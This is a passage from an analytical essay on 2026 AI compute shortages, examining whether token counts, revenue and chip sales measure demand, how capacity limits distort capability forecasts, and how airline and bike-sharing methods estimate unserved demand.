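Growth rates are the stronger part of the case for a coming shortage. The computing power of the world's chips grows about 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed about 4.1-fold. The slower of the two limits capacity in the long run, so capacity for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, grows around tenfold a year.

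At those rates, the ratio of traffic to capacity grows by a factor of about 2.9 a year. The time until traffic reaches capacity depends mostly on whether the world token count includes prompts. With medium prompts, it would take two months if all 5 billion tokens were output, but more than three years if they include prompts. The earlier worked example of demand growing tenfold a year started from an invented ratio of demand to capacity, and these estimates do little to narrow the plausible range for that ratio.

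The tenfold figure is on the high side for Google. Pichai reported that monthly tokens rose sevenfold in the year to May 2026, from roughly 480 trillion to 3.2 quadrillion. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an intermediate figure of 1.3 quadrillion for October 2025, which implies annual growth rates of about 11-fold in the first five months and 4.7-fold in the next seven. Even the slower rate exceeds 3.4-fold, but the gap had already narrowed considerably when Epoch AI published its estimate.

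### Who had the chips

Anthropic was metering its customers at peak hours in the same spring that these calculations found capacity to spare. Most of that capacity belonged to someone else. In a separate article that month, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the five best-equipped AI developers had at the end of 2025, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | H100 equivalents |
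|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | probably under 2 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | roughly 1 million |
| World total in operation | 12–16 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed how much power its data centres could draw. Google and Meta each own more computing power than OpenAI rented, but they divide it among many uses, and the share that goes to their leading models is partly guesswork. The world total is also uncertain. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, but the number in operation depends on how long installation takes. The five developers had clearly less than half of the total if installation takes three months, but their share could come close to half if it takes six.

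Anthropic had perhaps 6 or 7 percent of the world's working AI chips at the start of the quarter in which its run-rate revenue tripled. A company with that small a share and such fast growth can run out of capacity to sell even while the world has plenty of chips.

The AI chips that the leading developers did not use were in use elsewhere. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers as well as companies using Gemini. Meta needs a great deal to choose the posts and advertisements on Instagram and Facebook. Smaller developers, open models, video generators and biology laboratories also use some. Epoch AI found only that the leading developers were not using this computing power, but 虎嗅网's *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (2026), an article on wasted chips from a Chinese business site, cites the finding as evidence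 that large amounts of computing power are idle or held in reserve.

Electricity use supports the same conclusion. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) calculate that the electricity AI used in the United States in 2024 could have produced 44,500 tokens a day for every person on Earth, compared with actual use of about 125 per person. They infer that a shortage of installed chips, not energy, limited output. But installed chips did use that electricity, about 65 terawatt-hours. By the paper's own estimate of energy per token, the tokens people used account for less than 0.3 percent of it. Unless the token count or the energy estimate is far too low, nearly all the electricity went to something other than answering requests, such as training.

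Computing power moves toward the companies that need it most, but slowly. xAI leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and Meta is setting up a business to rent out its own chips. Matsuoka reads both as signs that two of the largest buyers had decided they bought more than they needed. But an owner might equally rent out chips it could use because Anthropic offered more than the owner would earn by using them.

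While such transfers last, the leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's chip supply grows. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the total and kept up that pace, they would have two-fifths in about two and a half years and four-fifths within five. After that, the supply of new chips would limit them directly.

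### The claim that most enterprise chips sit idle

Some writers go further and attribute the shortage largely to waste. Sherman's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (2026) contrasts companies whose chips sit idle with start-ups that cannot get any. The 95 percent figure matches Cast AI's measurement of average GPU utilisation, which was 5 percent.

Cast AI, which sells software that cuts this kind of waste, measured its customers' systems between January 2025 and April 2026, before the customers turned that software on. All of the systems ran in the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google on Kubernetes, a program that manages work across groups of servers called clusters. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) gives the sample size as 23,000 clusters.

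These measurements come from a large sample, but it consists of companies that later bought a product to reduce waste. They provide little evidence about OpenAI's or Anthropic's data centres, where most of the use in dispute takes place. A simple average across clusters would also give a tiny cluster as much weight as a huge one. Suppose 95 clusters have four chips each and use them 3 percent of the time, while five have 1,000 each and use them 60 percent of the time. Average utilization across the clusters is 6 percent, but the chips as a whole are in use 56 percent of the time. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* nevertheless applied the finding to "most AI GPUs".

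"Utilisation" also has several meanings. In one of Cast AI's examples, it rises from about 100 percent to between 200 and 300 percent, evidently because the chart compares the number of chips that programs requested with the number present. The 虎嗅网 article quotes Anjney Midha, who runs an AI infrastructure company, as saying that laboratories like xAI may use under 10 percent of their GPUs. The article interprets this as the share of a chip's theoretical calculating speed that goes into useful work. A chip can run continuously and still reach only 10 percent on that measure, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Better software could raise the figure, but the other 90 percent is not spare capacity that customers could rent.

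Surveys nonetheless suggest that idle corporate chips are common. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81 percent of enterprises running AI in production said in September that their GPUs sat idle at least half the time. The 102 respondents gave their impressions, not measurements. But the figure stayed between 77 and 81 percent across three monthly rounds with 385 respondents, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026). In December, Stevens relayed a similar complaint from ScaleOps in *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages* (2026). ScaleOps, like Cast AI, sells software for managing cloud resources.

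GPUs can sit idle during a compute shortage. According to 机器之心, many companies bought or reserved GPUs because they feared missing out, but their staff preferred the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which a company cannot install on its own chips. These companies pay for chips they barely use, while their employees still run into Claude's rate limits. Among companies with idle GPUs that planned to add a computing platform, 90 percent were considering public clouds or model providers, and only 8 percent were considering more hardware of their own.

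Cast AI adds that companies keep idle chips because they might not get them back, which worsens the shortage for everyone else. Chips that are reserved but idle should not count as capacity available to customers. The evidence of idle chips therefore gives little reason to doubt that AI developers face compute limits, but more reason to distrust chip sales as a measure of AI use.

### Whether tokens measure demand

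Token counts also have problems, some of which make demand look stronger than it was. Matsuoka raises five objections and concludes that underlying demand was growing two- to threefold a year in mid-2026, not the four- to sevenfold that published counts showed. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold, which is slower than demand according to the published counts but faster than demand according to Matsuoka.

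Some tokens are generated for people who didn't ask for AI. Google writes AI summaries above its search results, which reach more than 2.5 billion people a month, and the number of tokens this takes depends on Google's decisions about its search page. Tokens that customers request through Google's APIs are a better guide to demand. In May they came to 19 billion a minute, or about a quarter of Google's total, according to Pichai. Google's own programmers used more than 3 trillion tokens a day, or about 3 percent of the total.

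A single platform's count can also rise because customers move there from elsewhere. A company that stops buying directly from Anthropic and goes through OpenRouter adds to OpenRouter's traffic without using any more AI. Such moves don't change an accurate world total.

Selling tokens below cost also inflates the counts. Matsuoka points to China's price war, in which customers bought some tokens only because they were priced below cost. Third-party trackers put Chinese use near 180 trillion tokens a day in February 2026, six times the level of mid-2025. If that is right, China accounted for about two-fifths of the world's 5 billion tokens a second, so below-cost sales there could distort the global figure.

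The most serious objection is that tokens don't represent a fixed amount of work. On OpenRouter, an agent's request uses roughly 15 times as many tokens as a person's, and Matsuoka argues that much of the excess comes from agents rereading the same text. A ten-second video clip can count as 350,000 tokens, the same number as 39 of Epoch's standard requests. Prices also vary widely. In late May, Anthropic received about 42 percent of the money spent on OpenRouter but accounted for only about 11 percent of the tokens, so customers paid nearly six times as much per token, on average, for Claude as for other companies' models.

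Companies choose when to publish token counts, and they do so when growth is very fast. Growth in early 2026 came just as the use of agents was rising quickly. Anyone who extends those months into a yearly rate assumes that growth will continue at its fastest pace.

Employees can inflate the figures too. Uber encouraged its staff to use AI as much as possible and ranked its software engineers on a leaderboard by how much they used it, according to 机器之心, which cites Fortune. The company spent its entire 2026 AI budget within months. People in the industry call running up AI use in this way "tokenmaxxing". Uber paid for those tokens, so they were genuine sales, but if an engineer leaves an agent running to climb a leaderboard, the tokens it uses are not evidence that it was useful. Epoch AI's lower estimate of engineers' demand is based on Meta's staff, and it would be too high if they were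 under similar pressure to use AI.

For these reasons, the level of demand is hard to infer from token counts. Waste distorts growth estimates less, because the growth rate is unaffected if waste stays a constant share of all tokens. For total use to grow 5.5-fold in a year while useful demand grows only 2.5-fold, wasted or unwanted tokens would have to rise from nothing to 55 percent of the total, or from 20 percent to 64 percent. The spread of agents could have caused a rise of roughly this size, but Matsuoka offers the two- to threefold figure as a judgement, without deriving it from data.

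The counts also omit tokens that companies generate by running open models on their own machines, because the companies don't report them. Matsuoka expects much of the new demand in Japan and Europe to be met this way.

### What happened after May

Matsuoka argued in July that businesses had switched during the second quarter from using as many tokens as possible to using as few as they could, and proposed waiting for two quarters of new data before judging the effect. Only one full quarter, the third, has ended since that switch. It is the last row in Google's count of the tokens its API customers use:

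| Quarter | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 10 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion |

The first figure comes from Google (2025), the next two from Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), and the last from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

The series excludes search summaries and grew about 4.5-fold in a year. It grew roughly 40 percent in each of the two latest quarters, a pace of about 3.8-fold a year. Growth in this series had therefore not yet slowed to two- or threefold a year, though one quarter of data after the switch is too little to tell whether it will. Google may have won some of this traffic from rivals. Rijo cites Comscore figures in which Gemini's share of Americans' prompts to seven AI assistants rose from 17 to 30 percent between January and June, although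 these figures cover consumer assistants, not the API.

Growth of 3.8-fold is also close to the 3.4-fold growth of world capacity. Pichai said in July that Google was still short of supply, so the slowdown from the tenfold rate of the year before may reflect Google's capacity rather than slower growth in demand.

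## How shortages distort the figures used to check capability trends

Google's API token sales may have grown more slowly in 2026 because customers wanted less or because Google lacked chips. Anyone who uses such figures to judge how fast AI is improving has to decide which explanation is right. Since 2025, several analysts have compared revenue or usage with measures of AI ability while making little allowance for limits on computing capacity.

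### Published comparisons of revenue and ability

Progress in measured ability sped up before revenue growth did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its index to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Progress on that measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

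The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at annual rates of 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 7.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, according to You and Bye. Growth usually slows as companies get larger, so You and Bye treat each further quarter of rapid growth as evidence of where AI is heading. They suggest that coding agents may have passed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They note that growth may have slowed within 2026, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. Either a chip shortage or a fading threshold effect would produce that pattern, but they discuss only the threshold.

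In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers revenue alongside the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, and calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Todd mentions capacity once, when explaining why Anthropic's early 2026 growth pace of 81-fold a year seemed unlikely to last: there was not enough compute, and Anthropic could raise prices only so far. Yet Todd also proposes watching whether Anthropic's revenue stays on its faster trend or falls back to OpenAI's growth rate. If a compute shortage could cause that slowdown, the slowdown would be weak evidence about whether AI progress had sped up.

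The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue to grade its own predictions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted revenue, test scores, time horizons and computing power. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each had moved with the scenario and combined the results into a single estimate of about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while the best score on a coding benchmark was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85. The method counts revenue and computing power separately, so a shortage that held revenue down in 2025 would lower the estimated pace of AI progress, and correcting for it would raise the estimate.

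In August 2026 the group gave revenue a larger role. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) fitted a curve relating the leading developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch index. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and they estimated that the index was currently rising by 15 points a year. They then guessed how much a developer would be earning when AI could replace its human programmers, and used the curve to find the matching score. Methods based on time horizons and on how much AI speeds up programmers gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

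In the update, the AI Futures Project says that the curve leaves out other influences on revenue, such as the share of compute that serves customers and the profit margin on it. The forecasters used their judgement to allow for these. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but their median estimate of its current growth was five- to sevenfold a year.

Running the curve backwards shows how far a shortage could mislead someone who infers capability from revenue:

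index points gained = 15 × log₁₀(growth of revenue)

The formula gives 15 points for tenfold growth, but only 8 if a chip shortage holds growth to 3.4-fold. A reader would conclude that AI progress had nearly halved, when only the chip supply had changed.

The capability points are also uncertain. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores, then removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), but under two of three statistical methods, the estimated price change due to rising capability shrank by about half. Epoch AI combines benchmarks differently, so the same halving may not apply to its index. Still, any figure for revenue per point depends on the distances between models on the scale as well as their order.

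In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) listed five simple forecasting methods, none of which uses revenue. They extrapolate measures such as AI's judgement in research and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. A shortage of chips for customers doesn't directly affect these measures, although some rely on employees' reports of their own productivity.

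Served use is the right measure for calculating AI incident rates, with no correction for capacity, because a request that a provider refuses can't cause an incident. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI was causing fewer incidents per unit of use, much as road-safety researchers count deaths per mile driven. Their usage index, which combined user numbers, messages, tokens and business spending on APIs, rose about 19-fold between 2023 and 2025, while their incident index rose less than fourfold.

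### The likely direction of each error

When the question is how much customers wanted, a shortage affects the common series differently:

| Series | Likely effect of a shortage | Other sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue | Too low under quotas, less so if prices rise or capacity goes to the customers who pay most | Accounting rules can push it either way |
| Token volume | Too low, unless customers move to smaller models that produce more tokens per chip | Waste, subsidies and repeated text push it up |
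| User counts | Slightly too low, mainly when sign-ups close | They miss growth in use per person |
| Adoption surveys | Very little | They miss growth in use per person, and a share cannot pass 100 percent |
| Market shares | Too low for the provider that runs short, too high for rivals with room | They depend on whose customers the data cover |
| Cloud growth | Too low | It includes developers' training runs and ordinary business software |
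| Chip sales | Too low as a measure of what buyers wanted | They run ahead of use by weeks or months |

Shortages can distort revenue figures even when every customer finds a provider. If a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as its own revenue. Before 2026 OpenAI counted only 20 percent of comparable sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and You and Bye reported in August 2026 that the two companies' rules still differed. Suppose Anthropic turns away a cloud customer who spends $100 a month, and he buys the same amount of work at the same price from an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud. Under the 20 percent rule, the two developers' combined monthly revenue from him falls from $100 to $20. If he moved the other way, it would rise from $20 to $100.

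The amount of AI that a dollar buys also changes. Zhu found that the list prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At constant capability, prices fell by about 40 percent a year (uncertainty range 10 to 59 percent), because new models offered more for a similar price. At the central estimate, a company whose revenue doubles in a year has sold about 3.3 times as much AI, adjusted for quality (2 ÷ 0.6).

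Zhu's index of quality-adjusted prices rose by about 5 percent from January to July 2026, though the margin of error includes a moderate fall. Chips were scarce for much of that period, so sellers had less reason to compete on price, but seven months are too few to rule out chance. The index uses list prices, so it misses customers who moved to cheaper models.

For token volume, even the direction of the total error is uncertain, because quotas lower the count while waste raises it, and both grew in spring 2026.

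A less obvious defect of cloud revenue is that part of its growth comes from spending on making better models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their research compute from cloud companies, so when either starts a larger training run, cloud revenue rises immediately, months before anyone can use the resulting model. If cloud revenue and a capability index rise together, that is therefore not independent evidence that customers find the models useful.

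Chip sales are an even less direct measure of customers' use. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In a shortage, that rate reflects how many chips the factories could make. Installation then adds a delay, which can change. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave reported needing about three months to turn delivered hardware into revenue in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. If the world's stock of chips triples each year, cutting two months from installation puts about 20 percent more chips into operation with no additional sales (3^(2/12) ≈ 1.2).

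### Whether people use AI and how much

Adoption surveys ask whether a person or company uses AI at all. A quota changes the answer only if it cuts someone off completely. In the earlier example of 100 subscribers, a weekly cap cut total use by 43 percent. All 100 still used AI, so an adoption survey would have found no change.

People turned away by one provider can usually go to another. If three providers each closed sign-ups a fifth of the time, independently of one another, a newcomer would find all three closed less than 1 percent of the time. Real shortages tend to hit providers together, so the actual chance would be higher. But a survey would miss this newcomer only if she also found no free version or open model that met her needs.

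Surveys that count users are less affected by quotas, but they miss changes in how much each person uses AI. An employee who goes from asking one question a week to running five agents all day counts as one user both times, so AI could improve greatly without changing the survey results. Adoption surveys also saturate, as benchmarks do. About 47 percent of software engineers already used AI daily in mid-2025, so that share could only slightly more than double, however good the models became. Questions about hours or frequency of use capture more of the effect of better models, but quotas affect the answers more.

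User counts resemble surveys in this respect. Trout and colleagues include ChatGPT and Gemini user counts in their index as measures of how widely people use AI, and messages and tokens as measures of how intensively they use it. They left out company revenue, partly because subscription fees are a poor guide to how much subscribers use AI.

### When a better model appears to have no effect

Suppose a provider can serve 100 units a month and customers want exactly that much. In March it releases a better model, and demand doubles. The new chips it needs come online in September.

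| Month | Event | Latent demand | Capacity | Served demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| March | Better model released | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| April–August | | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| September | New chips start work | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| October–December | | 200 | 200 | 200 |

An analyst who compares use before and after March concludes that the new model made no difference. In September she sees use double, although nobody released anything that month. If the provider had launched a minor update in August, she might credit the update with the whole increase.

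Annual totals are misleading too. Suppose demand was 100 a month throughout the previous year and stays at 200 throughout the following one:

| Year | Latent demand | Growth | Served demand | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1,200 | | 1,200 | |
| Year of the release | 2,200 | 83% | 1,600 | 33% |
| Year after | 2,400 | 9% | 2,400 | 50% |

Use grows fastest in the year after the release, when demand has almost stopped growing, but over the two years together both double. Long comparisons are therefore less affected by this error than quarterly ones, provided capacity eventually catches up. A curve fitted to several years of revenue, such as the AI Futures Project's, is more reliable in this respect than the latest quarter's figure.

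Slow adoption, like a compute shortage, can delay the effect of a release on usage, but the length of the delay helps distinguish them. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that new models on OpenRouter gain users rapidly and level off within weeks. It is therefore hard to attribute a jump in use six months after a release to developers gradually discovering the model. This argument is weaker for large companies. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* points out that those with tested software built around one model probably adopt new ones more slowly.

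### When two unequal models appear equally popular

A shortage at one provider can raise the sales of another. Suppose customers want 100 units from model A and 40 from model B, but A's developer can serve only 60. Of the 40 units it turns away, 20 go to B, whose developer has room for them, and customers give up on the other 20. Each model then serves 60 units, so their market shares are equal, although 71 percent of the original demand was for A.

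Someone who judges quality by market share would conclude that B had caught up. A's developer then installs enough chips to serve another 20 units. A now serves 80 units, while B loses 10 units of overflow and serves 50. A's share rises from 50 to 62 percent and B appears to be declining, although neither the models nor customers' preferences have changed.

The size of the error depends on how many refused customers switch:

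| Share of A's overflow that goes to B | A serves | B serves | A's share | Total served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% | 100 |
| Half | 60 | 60 | 50% | 120 |
| All | 60 | 80 | 43% | 140 |
| With no shortage at A | 100 | 40 | 71% | 140 |

If everyone switches, total use correctly measures total demand, but the shares are most misleading. If nobody switches, B's figure is correct, but the total is least accurate.

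Switching is probably common among software developers. Fradkin found that many applications on OpenRouter use several models at once, so sending more work to a second one takes little effort. OpenRouter is a popular source of market share figures. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, OpenRouter's buyers are application developers who want the option to switch, while large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI developers' own consumer products are absent. Overflow probably distorts shares more on OpenRouter than in the market as a whole.

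Fradkin also found that some releases mainly attract new users while others mainly take them from rivals. A shortage would blur that distinction, because a popular new model from company A could raise use of company B's models in the same week if A ran short of capacity. Shortages may also have helped cheap models in 2026. Matsuoka reports that models priced under $1 per million input tokens rose from 18 percent of OpenRouter's requests in January to 41 percent by June, a period that includes Anthropic's tightest rationing. Companies trying to save money probably account for most of the shift, but some requests may have come from customers who could not get enough of a better model.

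### More computing power can raise both ability and revenue

Even perfect figures for revenue and capability would leave a harder problem, which is that a shortage can make the two rise together when better models have no effect on sales. Suppose a developer's customers don't care about improvements and would buy far more of last year's model than it can supply. Its computing power triples every year. It uses half for research, which adds 15 points a year to its score on a capability index, and half to serve customers, which triples its revenue. Revenue and the index both rise every year because computing power does, and revenue would have grown just as much without the better models.

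Statisticians call this a common cause, and it is a realistic worry in AI because companies use the same growing supply of chips to train better models and serve more requests. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of AI's progress so far to growing compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, close to the four- to fivefold growth in the computation used in the largest training runs. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

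Revenue also pays for more chips, which ties the two series even more closely together. Their correlation alone cannot show whether customers responded to better models or bought whatever the new chips could produce.

Investors' money could also be a common cause. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that much of the industry's 2026 revenue came from companies' trial projects and from compute commitments financed by suppliers, so it could keep rising whether or not the models became more useful. Another comment argued that revenue could instead understate progress, because if enough developers have models near the frontier, competition can hold revenue down however capable the models become.

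Two cases suggest that computing power is not the whole explanation. xAI had plenty of chips but few business customers before it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so chips alone evidently do not bring in revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than its compute bill. Better models are a plausible reason, though not the only one.

Separate figures for research and serving compute would make it easier to test whether revenue growth comes from added capacity or better models. To detect how far AI has automated research, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that developers track how much compute goes to training, evaluation, experiments, internal use of AI, and customers. If these records showed revenue rising in step with serving compute even in quarters without a better model, that would suggest capacity was driving the growth. If each unit of serving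 compute earns more after a major release, customers probably value the improvement. The paper rates the proposal as moderately to highly feasible because developers already track compute closely, although they would have to agree on how to classify each use. Chips on partners' clouds complicate the test, since a developer may be unable to move them from customers to research.

A cruder test is to check whether revenue rises before or after the index. A developer can use new chips to serve customers within weeks, while a model trained on them takes months to appear. If compute drives both series and ability has no effect on sales, revenue should usually rise before the index. If better models drive sales, revenue should rise after a release. But a shortage delays the response to a release, as in the March example, so the test works only when providers have spare capacity.

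### What scarce capacity is worth to buyers

A good reply to the common-cause argument is that customers in a shortage are still spending their own money. Todd argues that a company that pays more for AI is probably getting something more useful, and that competition from open models tends to keep the price below the value. Likewise, the imaginary developer's customers bought last year's model because it was worth at least its price to them.

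Todd applies the same reasoning to chips. As AI improves, the rent of a chip should approach the value of the work that one more chip makes possible. An H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent in spring 2026 and could, by Todd's estimate, run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. A typical American office worker costs about $50 an hour, so rents could rise far higher if AI became a full substitute for such workers and chips stayed scarce. The low rent in 2026 suggests that buyers did not yet value an AI worker at anything close to $50 an hour.

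A payment shows that a service is worth at least its price to the buyer, not that the service has improved. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a company, which pays $2 for it when capacity is plentiful and $4 when capacity is scarce. The provider's revenue from the task doubles, even though the AI does the same work and the company values it no more.

A cut in supply raises the price but lowers the quantity sold, so if both rise, buyers must want more at any given price. One-year rental prices for H100s rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026 while the world's stock of AI chips was growing, which is good evidence that demand for computing power increased. The reason for the increase is less certain, because developers also bid for chips to build future models. Token purchases by businesses that use models for their own work are better evidence that current models are useful, especially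 when those businesses keep paying after their trial projects end.

### Inferences that survive a shortage

Under the short-side rule, sales can never exceed demand at the going price, so what customers used and paid for is roughly a lower bound on what they wanted. If customers bought 100 units, they wanted at least 100. The bound has several limits:

- **It applies to the price customers actually paid.** A subscriber who pays $20 and uses $100 worth of tokens at list price has shown only that the month was worth $20 to him.
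- **It includes waste,** such as the tokens that engineers use to climb company leaderboards.
- **It works better for the industry than for one company.** Model B served 60 units in the earlier example, but only 40 of them came from customers who preferred it.
- **It applies to levels and not always to growth rates.** In the year after the March release, use grew 50 percent while demand grew only 9 percent. Growth in use is a lower bound on growth in demand only if the starting period had no shortage.

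The last limit affects the most popular use of these figures, treating revenue growth as a measure of growth in usefulness. When new chips arrive after a shortage, sales may rise much faster than demand. An analyst who wants a lower bound on growth should start from a period when customers could buy as much as they wanted.

Slow sales growth is much weaker evidence against a large improvement in models when capacity is full than when chips are plentiful. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that recent models are much better than earlier ones. With plentiful chips, she would expect slow growth 10 percent of the time if the models are much better and 60 percent of the time if they are not. Seeing slow growth under those conditions should lower her probability of a large improvement from 50 to 14 percent.

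Now suppose she knows that capacity limited sales throughout the period. Slow growth is then equally likely in both cases, and her estimate should stay at 50 percent. If she thinks there is an even chance that the limit applied, and a 70 percent chance of slow growth if it did, her estimate should be 38 percent. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on knowing whether chips were scarce. A much better model also makes a shortage more likely, which would bring her estimate still closer to 50 percent.

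Slow sales growth becomes useful evidence about demand again once capacity is no longer scarce. A provider that cuts prices, loosens its quotas and gives up rented chips is probably no longer turning many customers away. If its sales still grow slowly, demand for its models is probably lower than it expected. But customers may prefer a rival's model, so slow growth at one company is evidence against progress in AI as a whole only if sales across the industry also slow.

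## Ways to estimate the demand that was not served

When capacity limits sales, analysts have to estimate how much more customers would have bought. Airlines have the same problem because their booking systems stop recording demand for a cheap fare once it sells out. Methods used for airlines, shared bicycles and vending machines estimate the missing demand with data from times or products for which supply was not limited.

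### Airlines and sold-out fares

An airline sells seats on the same flight at several fares and closes the cheaper fares once it has sold as many seats at those prices as it wants to. To plan later flights, it needs to estimate how many more people would have booked if those fares had stayed open. Airlines call this "unconstraining".

*Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data* (Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff, 2012) describes a common rule of thumb. If a fare was open for 10 days of a 30-day month and 20 people booked it, the airline estimates demand at 20 × 30/10 = 60. The rule needs only the bookings and the dates when the fare was open, and it assumes demand was the same on closed days as on open ones.

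Expectation maximisation (EM) instead uses the fact that demand for a sold-out flight was at least as high as the booking limit. Suppose a 100-seat plane flies five times. Three flights get 70, 80 and 90 bookings, and the other two sell out. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20.

1. The airline averages all five figures and gets 88.
2. On a bell curve centred on 88, flights with demand above 100 have an average demand of about 112. The airline replaces the two figures of 100 with 112.
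3. It averages again and gets 93, which shifts the bell curve and raises the estimate for the full flights.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the figures settle, at about 114 for each full flight and 93.5 for the average.

Dropping the full flights would have lowered the average from 88 to 80, further from the corrected figure, because those flights had the highest demand.

Weatherford and Pölt (2002), in *Better unconstraining of airline demand data in revenue management systems*, compared six methods of estimating demand on simulated bookings and found expectation-maximization (EM) and a closely related method the most robust. When limits affected 60 to 80 percent of the data, these two methods estimated average demand to be 20 to 80 percent higher than the simplest methods did. Tests with a major American airline's bookings showed that better estimates of unserved demand could raise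 revenue by 2 to 12 percent.

Neither the rule of thumb nor this form of EM accounts for customers who switch. If a traveller finds one fare closed and buys another, the airline counts him twice, once in the second fare's sales and again in its estimate of lost demand for the first. Vulcano and colleagues cite estimates that airlines recapture 15 to 55 percent of the demand they turn away.

One method needs each product's sales, a record of when each was available, and the seller's market share. It assigns each product a weight for its attractiveness and assigns a weight of 1 to buying elsewhere or not at all. The model assumes that customers divide among the available options in proportion to these weights.

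Suppose customers choose among AI model A, model B and buying neither in proportion to weights of 2, 1 and 1. With both models available, 30 of 60 customers buy A, 15 buy B and 15 buy neither. If A is unavailable, 30 buy B and 30 buy neither. From B's 30 sales and the weights, an analyst can calculate that 30 people wanted A first and that half of B's customers were among them. Total demand for the two models is therefore 45. Adding the 30 people who wanted A to B's 30 sales would give 60, because it would count the 15 who switched to B twice.

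In practice she doesn't know the weights. The method starts with a guess, uses it to assign sales to customers' first choices, calculates new weights from the result, and repeats.

Sales data alone are not enough to determine how many customers there were. Thirty sales could mean that half of 60 customers bought something or that a tenth of 300 did, so the market share has to come from another source. In simulations, Vulcano and colleagues found that an error of 10 or 20 percent in the market share distorted the weights considerably but had a fairly small effect on estimates of first-choice demand.

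They also tested the method on an airline route with two daily flights, using bookings for 11 Mondays in 2004. Its predictions had a typical error of 6.3 bookings per product, compared with 21.9 for a method that filled closed periods with the average from open ones. But this test used bookings the airline had accepted, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for travellers the airline turned away.

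### Shared bicycles and lower limits

Gammelli, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) tested estimates of unserved demand against a known answer in *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes*. They took 379 days of rentals from a Copenhagen bike-sharing company, grouped them into three areas of the city, and marked the days on which an area ran out of bikes at some point, which made up 20 to 40 percent of the days. They then treated the recorded rentals as true demand, cut the figures for the marked days by a chosen percentage, and tried to recover the originals.

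Their model treats a marked day's figure as a lower limit, as Tobin's model does, but it fits demand with a flexible curve instead of a straight line, using the date, repeating patterns and the weather. The researchers compared it with a model that treated every figure as the actual demand and one that discarded the marked days.

When the cuts were small, taking the figures at face value worked about as well as treating them as lower limits. As the cuts grew, the face-value model became badly biased, while the lower-limit model recovered demand much more consistently. Discarding the marked days gave reasonable results, but mostly worse ones than the lower-limit model gave.

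Gammelli and colleagues acknowledge that the company really had run out of bikes on the marked days, so the "true" demand in the experiment was itself too low. The results show that the method can undo a cut the researchers made themselves, but not that it found every customer who wanted a bike.

### Vending machines that run out

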